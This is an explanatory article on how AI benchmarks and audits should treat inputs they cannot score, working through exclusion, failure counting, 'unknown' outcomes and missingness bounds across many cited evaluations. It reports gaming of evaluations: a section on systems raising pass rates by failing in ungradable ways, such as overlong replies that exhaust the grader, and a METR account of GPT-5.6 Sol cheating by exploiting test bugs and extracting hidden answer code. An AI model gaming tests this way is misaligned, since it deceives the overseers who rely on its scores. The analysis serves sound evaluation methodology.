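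### Equal counts do not imply equal errors

One defence of leaving out unscored inputs is that every system loses about the same number of them. In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to build web applications from 1,572 real user requests, and ran two AI agents on a subset of 165. Each application gets up to 24 scores between 0 and 100. Liu and colleagues leave out any score that can't be calculated, because a zero would distort the averages. They consider this reasonable because the number of unscorable cases per model "does not differ greatly".

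That argument is incomplete because equal counts make *u* the same for each system, but the error also depends on *m*. Suppose two systems each pass 855 of 900 scored inputs, an observed rate of 95%, and each have 100 unscored. If 90 of the first system's unscored inputs would pass and only 20 of the second's, the true rates are 94.5% and 87.5%.

The number of applications that WebCoderBench could not score also differs more between models than one would expect from the argument. For Layout Consistency, which measures whether page elements line up, it ranges from 505 (32% of requests) for GLM-4.5 to 1,236 (79%) for GPT-4o. For General Performance, which measures how fast a page loads, it ranges from 13 to 77 across the twelve models. GPT-4o, which finished last overall, has the highest count on both.

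Many unscored inputs are safe to leave out. Liu and colleagues checked them by hand and found that the main cause was that the application contained nothing to measure. A page with no images or video can't have a score for media quality, so leaving it out is correct.

The remaining causes are more worrying because a broken application can prevent scoring. Some pages never finished loading or closed immediately. Others caused timeouts or rendering errors in the external tool that measures performance. In some cases, the tested model had repeated a single character for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the grader could no longer follow its instructions. A user who opened one of these pages would probably think it had failed. If these pages would have scored low, leaving them out raises the average of whichever model produces the most broken pages.

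Leaving out broken pages cannot explain GPT-4o's last place, since counting them as failures would lower its pass rate further, and it already trails by a wide margin. But ninth and tenth place, in the middle of the table, are only 0.01 percentage points apart, so a small difference in what was left out could swap them.

### What 402 excluded calls did to a benchmark

Auditors sometimes exclude a scored result because they no longer trust the verdict. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen voice agents on 300 simulated calls each to an electricity company, 4,200 in total, with another AI model playing the customer. They excluded 402 calls: 305 in which the simulated customer broke its instructions, 60 with a confirmed wrong verdict, and 37 in which the platform lost the session. They kept calls in which the voice agent itself failed to run and counted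 them as failures.

The excluded calls have recorded verdicts, so the formula can be checked against them. Of the 402 excluded calls, 36 (9.0%) had passed, compared with 29.1% of the remaining calls. The excluded share was 9.6%, so the formula gives a rise of 9.6% of the 20-point gap, or 1.9 points. The pooled completion rate rose by the same amount, from 27.2% to 29.1%.

The lower figure is not the true rate, though, because many of the excluded verdicts were unreliable. In a check of 116 suspected errors, Meyer and colleagues found 43 calls wrongly marked as failures and one wrongly marked as a pass. Without the faults, the excluded calls would probably have passed more than 9.0% of the time. We don't know how much more, so it is also unclear whether 29.1% is too high.

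Excluding the 36 passes was a sensible precaution. A simulated customer who skips a request or volunteers an answer makes the call easier, so some of those passes may have been undeserved. Removing only the 366 failures would have made the completion rate 29.8%.

The effect varied more across systems than the pooled rate suggests. The top nine kept their places, but Vapi, a commercial voice platform, lost 90 of its 300 calls, and only one of those 90 had passed. Its completion rate rose from 14.7% to 20.5%, and it moved from 14th place to 11th. Deepgram lost only 12 calls and fell from 10th to 12th, although its rate barely changed.

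In most of Vapi's excluded calls, the agent used filler phrases while it looked something up, and these led the simulated customer to hang up despite instructions to wait. Meyer and colleagues attribute the hang-ups to the simulated customer, which did break its instructions. But Vapi's agent produced the phrases, and a real customer might hang up too. Vapi's rank therefore depends on whether those calls count as its failures. Readers can see this only because the paper gives both completion rates for every system, along with the number of calls excluded and the reasons.

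### When missing evidence counts as a pass

An audit can also overstate its pass rate by counting unscored inputs as passes instead of dropping them. Some software does this because it treats the absence of a detected problem as a pass. In the running example, this would give 955/1,000, or 95.5%. That is only half a point above the observed rate, so the mistake would be easy to miss. The gap is much larger when few of the scored inputs pass.

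*Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* found a large error of this kind in archived records from the Mayo Clinic. In radiotherapy planning, software outlines the organs that the radiation should avoid. Two other programs then decided whether each outline could pass or needed human review. Of 3,968 records, 1,167 had no software outline for an organ that the clinician had outlined.

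An empty outline has no dose measurements. The rules labelled an outline as risky only if a measurement was out of range, so all 1,167 empty outlines were labelled as showing no problem. Both programs passed every one of them, and they made up about 76% of everything each program passed.

The first program's pass rate depends heavily on how the empty outlines are counted:

| Treatment of the 1,167 empty outlines | Passed | Pass rate |
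|---|---|---|
| Passed by default | 1,524 of 3,968 | 38.4% |
| Left out | 357 of 2,801 | 12.7% |
| Sent to human review | 357 of 3,968 | 9.0% |

A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. In a separate experiment on public data, the researchers trained another program that distinguished risky outlines from safe ones fairly well. It still passed all 544 test cases that lacked the necessary evidence, 542 of which the researchers had deliberately emptied. These cases had some of the lowest risk scores, so tightening the threshold on a validation set removed usable outlines before it removed all the empty ones. A rule that sent any case with missing evidence to review eliminated the problem and left every other decision unchanged.

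The study shows that a program can be reasonably good at detecting bad outlines and still pass every missing one. It doesn't show how often this happens in clinics. The Mayo records include four versions of each outline from different stages of training, no clinician confirmed the risk labels, and the researchers did not re-examine the original images to find out why the outlines were empty.

### The incentive to be hard to score

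If unscored inputs are left out of the denominator, a system can raise its observed pass rate by failing in ways the grader can't judge. For example, a system that passes 855 of 1,000 inputs has a pass rate of 85.5%. If 100 of its 145 failures were in a form the grader could not score, the observed rate would be 855/900, or 95.0%, even though the system passed no additional inputs. If the unscored inputs counted as passes, the rate would be 95.5%.

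A developer could exploit this deliberately, for instance by making a model's replies so long that the grader has no room left for a verdict. It can also happen unintentionally. A developer who compares several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest observed pass rate will tend to favour a version whose failures go unscored over one whose failures get scored. Training a model on the same scores could have a similar effect if training skips unscored replies. Vapi rose three places because of exclusions, with no sign that its maker wanted them.

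A related incentive exists on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. Providers could privately test several variants of a model, retract submissions, and put only the best variant on the public leaderboard. They gain in the same way as they would from leaving out unscored inputs, because poor results disappear from the published figures, although these variants did have results. The study recommends banning the retraction of submissions and limiting the number of private variants.

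*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, removes much of the incentive to return an unreadable answer by scoring empty and malformed answers as zero, as Inspect does. It also gives a zero when a submission is missing or the model uses up its budget before submitting anything. It leaves out only failures outside the model's control, such as an error at the company hosting the model.

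The rule works only if the auditor can tell whether the tested system or the measuring equipment caused a failure. That is hard when a simulated customer hangs up because of the agent's filler phrases, or when a grader refuses to read a harmful reply. In both cases the equipment failed in response to something the tested system did. If the auditor always attributes such failures to the equipment, there is still an incentive to cause them.

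## Should an unscored input be left out, counted as a failure or reported as unknown?

An auditor with 100 unscored inputs has to decide how to report them. In the running example, leaving them out gives a pass rate of 95.0%, and counting them as failures gives 85.5%. Reporting them as a third outcome gives 85.5% passed, 4.5% failed and 10.0% unknown. All three results are arithmetically correct, but they support different claims.

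### Leaving unscored inputs out

The main reason to leave unscored inputs out of a pass rate is that the rate should describe the tested system, and a crash in the grader is not something the system did. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which sets out a method for profiling language models for particular applications, describes a network outage that left 109 units of work labeled "FAILED". It advises other teams that "An outage must not look like a bad agent". Taking those labels literally would have meant blaming the agent for failures it may have had no part in.

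Testing tools are often faulty. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, looked for 15 kinds of fault, from narrow question sets to errors in extracting and scoring answers, and found 34 cases among 120 combinations of benchmark and fault. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked the outputs of other models, and about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs (9.7%) got no label because the checker failed. Smaller checkers tended to fail more often than larger ones. If missing labels counted as failures, a system's score would fall whenever the auditor chose a less reliable checker, even though the system's outputs were the same.

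Leaving out unscored inputs sets no limit on how many can be excluded. A system that gave only ten readable replies out of 1,000 would score 100% if those ten were correct. The remaining cases may also be unrepresentative. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives the same warning about participants whom researchers exclude after assigning them to a treatment.

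A defender of the rule can reply that the auditor only has to publish how much was left out. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how language models assign responsibility and blame, leaves out the 1.51% of outputs that contain no readable answer. It also publishes the share of valid outputs for each model, task and prompt style, because a model that seldom gives a readable answer "should not be assessed from its agreement score alone". The system with ten readable replies would then show a score of 100% beside a valid share of 1%, which would mislead few readers. But it would still rank first on a leaderboard sorted by score, and readers still wouldn't know how the missing 99% would have scored.

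### Counting them as failures

If unscored inputs count as failures, a system gains nothing by being hard to score. The rule also suits a claim about what the audit has shown to succeed. The audit confirmed only 855 passes, and scoring the other 100 inputs could not lower that number.

There is also a practical argument for counting unreadable outputs as failures. *LDU-Bench* (2026), which tests models on finding defects in images from chip manufacturing, keeps these outputs in the denominator, scores them as wrong and does not repair them by hand, because a model that ignores the required format is of no use in an automated review process. If an engineer's software can't read the reply, the engineer has no defect report, even if the model identified the defect. This argument applies to malformed replies, as Inspect's default does, but not to malformed grades.

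The best-known precedent is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. Some patients then stop taking the treatment, and others stop turning up. If the researchers analyse only those who stayed, the groups may no longer be alike. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2024) gives the example of migraine patients who leave a study because they think their treatment isn't working. The patients who remain are the ones it seemed to help.

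The intention-to-treat rule guards against this by keeping every assigned patient in the analysis. Chaplin and Dwan divide it into two principles:

- Researchers analyse patients in the group to which they were assigned, whatever treatment they actually took.
- Researchers measure the outcome for every patient they assigned.

The term has no agreed definition, and some researchers use it when they apply only one of the two principles. The second principle is also hard to apply when a patient has disappeared, because there is no outcome to measure. Researchers then have to fill the gap, for example by assuming that the treatment failed or by using multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. Keeping a case in the denominator and counting it as a failure are therefore separate decisions, although audits that borrow the rule often make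 both at once.

### What the failure rule assumes

In trials of stop-smoking treatments, researchers usually assume that anyone who doesn't report back is still smoking. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) estimate in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* that about 80% of reports on such trials use this assumption, and they distinguish two arguments for it.

A trial of a treatment to help people quit smoking can count missing people as failures in two ways. The first is to define the bad outcome as "smoking or missing". This makes no assumption about the missing people, but Jackson and colleagues think the result has little clinical interest, because quitting improves a person's health whether or not they report it. The second is to keep smoking as the outcome and assume that every missing person smokes. This assumption needs evidence. *An exploration of the missing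 data mechanism* gives the usual reasons for it: people who quit are keen to say so, and people who relapse are embarrassed. Researchers telephoned 50 patients who had missed appointments in a hospital trial and found that all of them had gone back to smoking, but the sample was small, and patients in other settings may behave differently.

The same two arguments apply to an audit. An auditor can say "We confirmed a pass on 85.5% of inputs" without assuming anything about the 100 unscored inputs, but to say "The system fails on 14.5% of inputs" the auditor must assume that all 100 would have failed. The first statement is also more useful in an audit than its equivalent in a smoking trial, because someone deciding whether to rely on a system can reasonably refuse to credit a pass that nobody observed.

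The second statement also has a statistical problem. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* objects that filling each gap with a single value treats a guess as an observation, so the margin of error doesn't allow for the guess being wrong. The interval of 83.2% to 87.5% around 855/1,000 has this problem if a reader takes it as a range for the system's true pass rate, which could be as high as 95.5%.

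Counting missing results as failures can favour whichever side of a comparison has fewer of them. Jackson and colleagues reanalysed a smoking trial in which 28% of the control group and 18% of the treatment group had no recorded outcome. With those people left out, the odds of smoking in the treatment group were 0.71 times the odds in the control group. Counting them as smokers lowered the ratio to 0.62. The rule is meant to be cautious, but it made the treatment look more effective because it counted a larger share of the control group as smokers without a recorded outcome. Neither result rules out a treatment with no effect, and the researchers offer the analysis only as an illustration. The same rule could skew a comparison of two audited systems if the grader fails to score inputs more often for one of them.

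### Two evaluations that keep every case

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) applies the intention-to-treat rule to AI agents that help banks check their credit models. A bank can already run fixed software checks without an agent, so the proposed method credits an agent only for faults those checks don't report. The test material has six versions of an invented credit-scoring model with five planted faults. The fixed checks report three of the faults, which leaves two for the agent to find.

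Suppose an agent audits two cases, each with one fault to find. In the first, a developer's note describes the model's accuracy as acceptable, although 45 people in one segment defaulted where the model predicted 20. In the second, a study of a new input lacks the evidence needed to judge the input's effect on different groups of people. The agent finds the first fault but returns an invalid output for the second case. If reviewers count only the outputs they could score, the agent missed none of the one fault counted, and its miss rate is 0.0. Under the intention-to-treat rule, an invalid output misses every fault it was supposed to find, so the agent missed one of two, and its miss rate is 0.5.

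The jump is so large because the worked example has only two faults, and Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent. A more telling case is an earlier version of the test software, which dropped missing and invalid outputs from the denominator of the miss rate and still passed all 62 of its own checks. An AI-assisted review found the defect before submission.

The rule also counts an output as a miss if no reviewer scored it. That would be an unfair measure of the agent's ability, but it makes more sense for measuring what the bank gains by using the agent, because an unreviewed finding can't yet change a decision.

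*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that turn an engineering request, such as one for a steel frame, into a computer model, an analysis and sometimes a report. Each check on a run has one of four outcomes: pass, fail, inapplicable or unavailable. A check is inapplicable if the scenario doesn't call for it, and unavailable if the scenario does but the run timed out, a record is missing or the software couldn't read the result. The paper leaves inapplicable checks out of the denominator and counts unavailable ones as failures.

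Which checks apply depends on the scenario and is fixed before anyone sees the results. For example, three of the 50 scenarios based on images or drawings don't require the agent to reconstruct a structure. With three runs of each scenario, that leaves 47 × 3 = 141 outcomes per system for the reconstruction checks, however many runs crash. An auditor therefore can't improve a score by relabelling a crash as "not applicable".

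Qin and colleagues restricted the agents to general-purpose guidance in 1,350 runs. Of these, 337 produced a structural model that matched the reference, and 329 of those also produced matching numerical results. The numerical comparison requires a matching model, so an evaluator who counted only the runs that reached it would report 329/337, or 97.6%. Qin and colleagues keep all the runs in the denominator and report 329/1,350, or 24.4%. Both rates are correct, but an engineer who wants to know how often the agent gets from a request to the right numbers needs the second.

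The same rule counts missing records and unreadable results against the agent, even though they may not be its fault. Qin and colleagues reduce that problem by rerunning cases after infrastructure faults, and they log 88 such reruns separately from the 4,950 scored outcomes. The released records give only totals, so readers can't tell what caused the faults. Some infrastructure faults may also still be counted as agent failures. The breakdown of failed runs groups them by stage of work and has no separate category for unavailable results.

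### Not every non-pass is a system failure

Counting unscored inputs as failures is hardest to defend where the equipment is unreliable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 runs in which an agent operated a website or desktop software and the benchmark recorded a failure. Two language models separately reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

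| What the review found | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent had succeeded, but the scorer rejected the result | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The evidence was unclear | 5 | 3.3% |

In one of the 16 scorer errors, the benchmark marked an agent's correct list of five book recommendations as wrong. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another sent the agent to a search engine that returned an error, and then to one that required proof that the user was human.

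These runs were scored wrongly rather than left unscored. They are still relevant to the rule of counting unscored inputs as failures, because an auditor who applies it has even less evidence than these scorers had. In this sample, the agent had not failed in 23 of the 150 runs recorded as failures, or about one in six.

That proportion doesn't transfer to other audits. The researchers took a set number of runs from each benchmark, and the share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on two others. They sampled only recorded failures, so the audit can't show how often these benchmarks pass an agent that failed. Correcting only the wrong failures would raise every score, and correcting the wrong passes too might offset some of that increase.

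Supporters of the failure rule can accept all this if they label an input that hit a grader error "not confirmed as a pass" instead of "failed", which may be false. The 85.5% is then a lower limit on the pass rate for these 1,000 inputs, provided the recorded passes are right.

### When a failure is the reassuring result

Counting unscored inputs as failures is cautious only when a pass is the reassuring result. In audits that test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system, the reassuring result is a failure.

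Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at such a task. It succeeds in 45 and fails in 855, and the other 100 end when the test environment crashes. These are the running example's counts with success and failure swapped.

| Treatment of the 100 crashed attempts | Success rate at the dangerous task |
|---|---|
| Count as model failures | 45/1,000 = 4.5% |
| Leave out | 45/900 = 5.0% |
| Count as successes | 145/1,000 = 14.5% |

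Scoring the crashed runs as failures gives the lowest estimate of the danger, and leaving them out barely changes it. The cautious figure of 14.5% is not a best estimate, since most of the crashed attempts may well have been failing. Still, crashed runs shouldn't count as harmless by default, because an attempt to break into a system could be what crashed the environment. In that case, the crashed runs might include more near-successes than the others.

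Clinical trials have a version of this problem. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* describes the intention-to-treat rule as conservative in superiority trials, which try to show one treatment is better than another. The rule counts patients who don't take the treatment, which dilutes its apparent effect and makes superiority harder to show. In a trial that tries to show a new treatment is no worse than an old one, the same dilution makes the two look more alike, which is the result the sponsor wants.

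Some StructureClaw scenarios contain invalid or missing information, and the agent should not run an analysis. A run that crashed would also contain no analysis, so Qin and colleagues sensibly require positive evidence as well, such as a request for clarification. A test of dangerous capability could similarly count a failure only when the records contain a complete but unsuccessful attempt by the model.

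An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

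GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
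|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR had complete records of the disputed runs and knew what the model had done, but what should count as success was an open question. The figures therefore show how much the choice of scoring rule can change a result, not how much would be lost if a grader could not read the same number of runs.

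There are reasonable arguments against all three figures. Counting cheating runs as successes gives 270 hours, which is probably far too high because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. METR also considers its tasks unreliable at that length. Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have finished the task honestly, and it gives the lowest estimate of a capability that METR was assessing for its dangers. Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks that provide much of the information about the upper end, so the interval became too wide to be useful.

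METR doesn't treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have thought that the time horizon was enough to support that conclusion.

### Reporting unknown as a third outcome

The third rule is to report unscored inputs as unknown, without guessing whether they would have passed. In the OB-CAIE method, Hollek and colleagues report a pass rate, a fail rate and a "cannot be determined" rate for the criteria an evaluation covered. The three rates add up to 1. In the running example, with one criterion per input, they would be 0.855, 0.045 and 0.100.

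Their software enforces the distinction by requiring at least one piece of evidence for every pass or fail. A judgement with insufficient evidence must be recorded as "cannot be determined". If a grader gives no judgement, the input can't be counted as a pass, as happened with the empty outlines in the radiotherapy study, or as a fail.

People who have to act on an audit often object that they can't reach a decision from three rates. The second system from the previous section has more confirmed passes than the first (93.0% against 85.5%) but also more confirmed failures (7.0% against 4.5%), so a buyer can't rank the two without deciding how to count the unknowns.

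That is inconvenient, but the audit hasn't established which system is better, and a single score would settle the question by a rule that the buyer might never see. An auditor can also publish one main score next to the separate counts. *CausalEvo* (2026), which tests AI agents on six health tasks, reports accuracy over all 120 cases as its main measure, along with separate counts of correct, incorrect and invalid outputs. Readers who prefer another rule can use the counts to calculate their own figure, which they couldn't do from the accuracy alone.

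A more serious weakness is that "unknown" can hide awkward results. If a high unknown rate has no consequences, developers have as much incentive to make their systems hard to score as they do when the auditor leaves unscored inputs out. One remedy is to set a limit in advance. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 24 agent outputs, and it will count as unsuccessful if fewer than 20 are structurally complete or if reviewers can't independently score more than 90% of the material. These limits are only proposals so far, but under them a large unknown share would itself make the pilot unsuccessful.

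"Unknown" can also combine very different events. A network fault, a grader's refusal and a missing reference answer would all add to the same 10.0%. Reporting a separate count for each cause helps, but sometimes these counts can't be produced later. *CausalEvo* had only one invalid output among the final results for its own method, but the records don't show what caused it.

### Matching the rule to the claim

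Drug regulators faced a similar choice and started from the question the trial was meant to answer. ICH (2020), guidance from the body that coordinates technical standards for medicines between countries, distinguishes a patient who stops taking the treatment from one who leaves the study. Researchers have to address stopping treatment in the trial's question by specifying, for example, whether they want to know how well a drug works for everyone who is prescribed it or only for people who keep taking it. Leaving the study creates missing data, which ICH training material describes as a limitation to be handled in the statistical analysis, not as part of the question.

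The same distinction helps with audits. A refusal by the tested system is like a patient stopping treatment, because it is something the system did and users will encounter it. The auditor has to say whether the claim is about how good the system's answers are when it gives them or how often users get a good answer. An unreadable grade is like a patient leaving the study, because it leaves a gap in the evidence for either claim.

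One study can need more than one rule. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives language models multiple-choice questions in their original form and in an altered form with no valid option, where the right response is to abstain. On the original questions, it counts a completed reply with no readable choice as incorrect, because the model's task was to choose. On the altered questions, it calculates the abstention rate from readable replies only and tracks unreadable ones separately, because they are neither abstentions nor wrong choices.

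The table below shows how the rules apply to the claims readers are most likely to meet. Its figures come from the running example, except in the row on dangerous capability, which uses the version with success and failure swapped.

| Claim | Treatment of unscored inputs | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| How the system did on the replies that got a verdict | Leave them out and state how many there were | 95.0% of 900, with 100 unscored |
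| How often the audit demonstrated success | Keep them in the denominator as "not confirmed" | 85.5% |
| How often a user gets a usable result | Count gaps that the system caused as failures, and rerun or report the rest | Depends on the causes |
| The system can't do something dangerous | Treat them as possible successes until a rerun settles them | Up to 14.5% |
| One system is better than another | Report them as unknown and check whether the order holds however they might have turned out | Undecided for 855 passes with 100 unscored against 930 with none |

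Financial auditors have a rule that sampled items they can't test count as failures. For the last two rows, the auditor needs the range of results that the unscored inputs allow, and can calculate it from the three counts alone.

Some gaps don't fit any row well, such as a harmful reply that the grader refuses to score. Leaving the reply out would hide it, and counting it as a failure would assume a verdict nobody reached. The auditor can send such replies to a second grader or a person, and report any that still have no verdict as unknown, with the refusal as the reason.

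## How is the uncertainty from unscored inputs calculated?

A pass rate from an audit with unscored inputs is uncertain because the auditor tested only a sample of the inputs the system might receive, and because part of that sample has no verdict. Statisticians have a standard method for each problem and several ways to combine the methods. The basic calculations need only three counts, which in the running example are 855 passes, 45 failures and 100 unscored inputs.

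### Sampling error among the scored inputs

The 95% confidence interval around 855/900, from 93.4% to 96.2%, comes from a method that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. It uses the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate. If the true rate is *p* and the sample has *n* inputs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Wilson's interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, because about 95% of samples have a rate within that distance of the true rate.

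For example, if the true rate were 93%, the standard error for 900 inputs would be 0.85 points. The observed 95% is 2.35 standard errors above 93%, so 93% is outside the interval. A true rate of 94% is only 1.26 standard errors away, so it is inside. Solving for the two values that are exactly *z* standard errors from the observed rate *s* gives the limits:

limits = (*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

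With *s* = 0.95, *n* = 900 and *z* = 1.96, this is (0.9521 ± 0.0144)/1.0043, or 93.4% to 96.2%.

This interval describes all applicable inputs only if the other 100 would have passed at about the same rate.

### The range that the unscored inputs allow

Missingness bounds don't need that assumption, because they count every unscored input first as a failure and then as a pass:

lower bound = passes / all applicable inputs = 855/1,000 = 85.5%

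upper bound = (passes + unscored) / all applicable inputs = 955/1,000 = 95.5%

The distance between the bounds always equals the unscored share, here 10 points. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture slides, makes the same point about houses that never go on sale. Anywhere from none to all of them would have sold if offered, so the uncertainty about the overall chance of a sale equals the share of houses that were not offered.

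The statistician William Cochran worked out bounds of this kind for surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski revived the idea from 1990 onwards as part of his work on partial identification, the study of what can be learned from data that narrow a quantity to a range without determining its value. Horowitz and Manski (1995) applied the idea to people who don't answer surveys. Except in special cases, a single estimate for the whole population requires an untestable assumption about the missing people, which bounds avoid.

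The confidence interval covers only the top 2.1 points of this 10-point range, from 93.4% to 95.5%. For the pass rate on all 1,000 inputs to fall inside the interval, at least 79 of the 100 unscored inputs would have to pass.

Missingness bounds don't show which value in the range is most likely. The midpoint, 90.5%, is correct only if exactly half of the unscored inputs would pass, and there is usually no reason to expect that. An auditor who knows something about the unscored inputs can narrow the range by stating explicit assumptions. For example, if those inputs would pass at least half the time but no more often than the scored ones, the range is 90.5% to 95.0%. A reader who doubts either assumption can use the full range.

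### Bounds on a comparison

The same reasoning gives bounds on the difference between two systems. Zhang used them to re-examine a tie in *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (Zhang, 2026), which compared two versions of an AI agent that answers questions about software source code. One version kept its full history, and the other replaced old search results with short excerpts to save space. The test software ran the two versions one after the other, but never ran the second if the first used up its 12 requests without answering.

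In the 15 pairs where both versions gave an answer, each version was right 12 times. Zhang then considered all 27 pairs, counting a version that ran out of requests as a failure and treating the ten versions that never ran as unknown. The full-history version had between 14 and 21 successes, and the version with excerpts had between 12 and 15. The version with excerpts therefore had between nine fewer successes (12 − 21) and one more (15 − 14) than the full-history version.

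The tie came from dropping the pairs in which an agent had run out of requests, which happened more often with excerpts. The full count still doesn't prove excerpts are worse, because the range includes zero. It also covers one model and one set of recorded runs, so Zhang makes no claim about how the two versions would perform elsewhere.

### Bounds on published agent benchmarks

A benchmark can report a verdict for every run even when it lacks the evidence to support some of them. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) checked five AI agent benchmarks against the records saved from each run. They wrote a checklist for each task, based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and sorted the runs by whether the records support the claimed outcome, contradict it, or can't settle it. Counting all the undecidable runs as failures, and then all of them as passes,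 gives the range in the third column.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Undecidable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (app tasks) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

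AndroidWorld has the widest range because many of its records don't show the state of the phone after the agent finished. Leaving out the undecidable half would give a pass rate of about 32%, little more than half the reported 61.0%. The records can't show which figure is more accurate. The released AndroidWorld material covers only 41 tasks, compared with 100 for each of the others, so the result may not hold for the whole benchmark.

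The reported scores for AgentDojo, tau3-retail and MiniWoB are above the top of their ranges. Missing evidence can't explain this, because the top of a range already counts every undecidable run as a pass. These benchmarks reported some successes that their own records contradict. In tau3-retail, for example, a run could pass even though a required action had failed.

The bounds also assume that every undecided case has a right answer. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026), by a different Gao, makes this condition explicit. It tests agents on tasks such as issuing refunds and handling permissions. Of 30 completed runs, 23 met all their obligations, two broke one, and five were unresolved, so the bounds on the pass rate are 76.7% and 93.3%. All five unresolved runs came from a test that withheld the reply to the agent's request for clarification. Without that reply, the task doesn't fully define what the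 agent should have done, so more evidence from the same run wouldn't settle whether the agent passed.

Gao also lists two interrupted runs separately. If these also counted as unknown, the bounds would be 23/32 (71.9%) and 30/32 (93.8%). Anyone who calculates bounds therefore has to say which runs the total includes.

### Two scores of 50.0 in a benchmark of online merchants

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026) makes these bounds part of the scoring rule for a benchmark of online merchants. The benchmark tests whether a merchant's website lets an AI shopping agent in, gives it enough information to decide on a purchase, and leaves evidence of what the merchant offered. The paper cites Gao and Zhou as the closest precedent for its handling of missing evidence.

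The benchmark has 20 metrics in five weighted groups, and the researchers fix which tests apply before anyone looks at the site. Each test is recorded as a pass, a failure or unknown. If the agent reads the pages and the information isn't there, the test is a failure. If the agent can't open the page, the meaning is unresolved or the scanning software breaks, the result is unknown. A barrier against bots counts as a failure on the access tests it blocks and as unknown on the tests of the pages behind it. The researchers can remove a test as not applicable only under a published rule.

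The weights of all the tests add up to 1. Let *C* be the total weight of the tests with a pass or fail, and *L* the total weight of the passes. Then:

observed score = 100 × *L*/*C*

lowest possible score = 100 × *L*

highest possible score = 100 × (*L* + 1 − *C*)

*C* corresponds to scoring coverage. With equal weights, the running example has *C* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.855, so its score is 95 and its bounds are 85.5 and 95.5.

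In the pilot, two websites both had an observed score of 50.0 when an agent that identified itself as a bot visited them. One was a hotel's site, where a barrier hid every offer and policy page. Tests with a verdict carried only 15% of the weight, and half of that weight was passes, so the bounds were 7.5 and 92.5. The other was a subscription service's site with 90% coverage. Half of its decided weight was also passes, so its bounds were 45 and 55. The hotel's result gives almost no information about its offers, but a reader who saw only the scores would think the two sites had done equally well.

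For three of the four merchants in the pilot, the researchers also had an AI assistant visit the site using a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step. The table compares the results for the hotel and an airline.

| Merchant | Visitor | Coverage | Observed score | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Declared bot | 15% | 50.0 | 7.5 to 92.5 |
| Hotel | Person's browser | 95% | 55.3 | 52.5 to 57.5 |
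| Airline | Declared bot | 15% | 0.0 | 0 to 85 |
| Airline | Person's browser | 100% | 90.0 | 90 to 90 |

The airline's 90.0 is above the upper bound for the declared bot because the bounds include the bot's failures on the access tests, which were caused by the barrier and carry 15% of the weight. The bounds show how far the unknown results could move the bot's own score, not how a different visitor would score.

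de Valois-Franklin and colleagues never show the observed score without its coverage and bounds. They rank a merchant only if coverage is at least 90% overall and at least 80% in each of the five groups. The group requirement is stricter than it looks, because in the pilot each group had only four tests. One unknown result lowers a group's coverage to 75%, so the hotel couldn't be ranked even at 95% overall. The running example, at 90%, would just meet the overall requirement.

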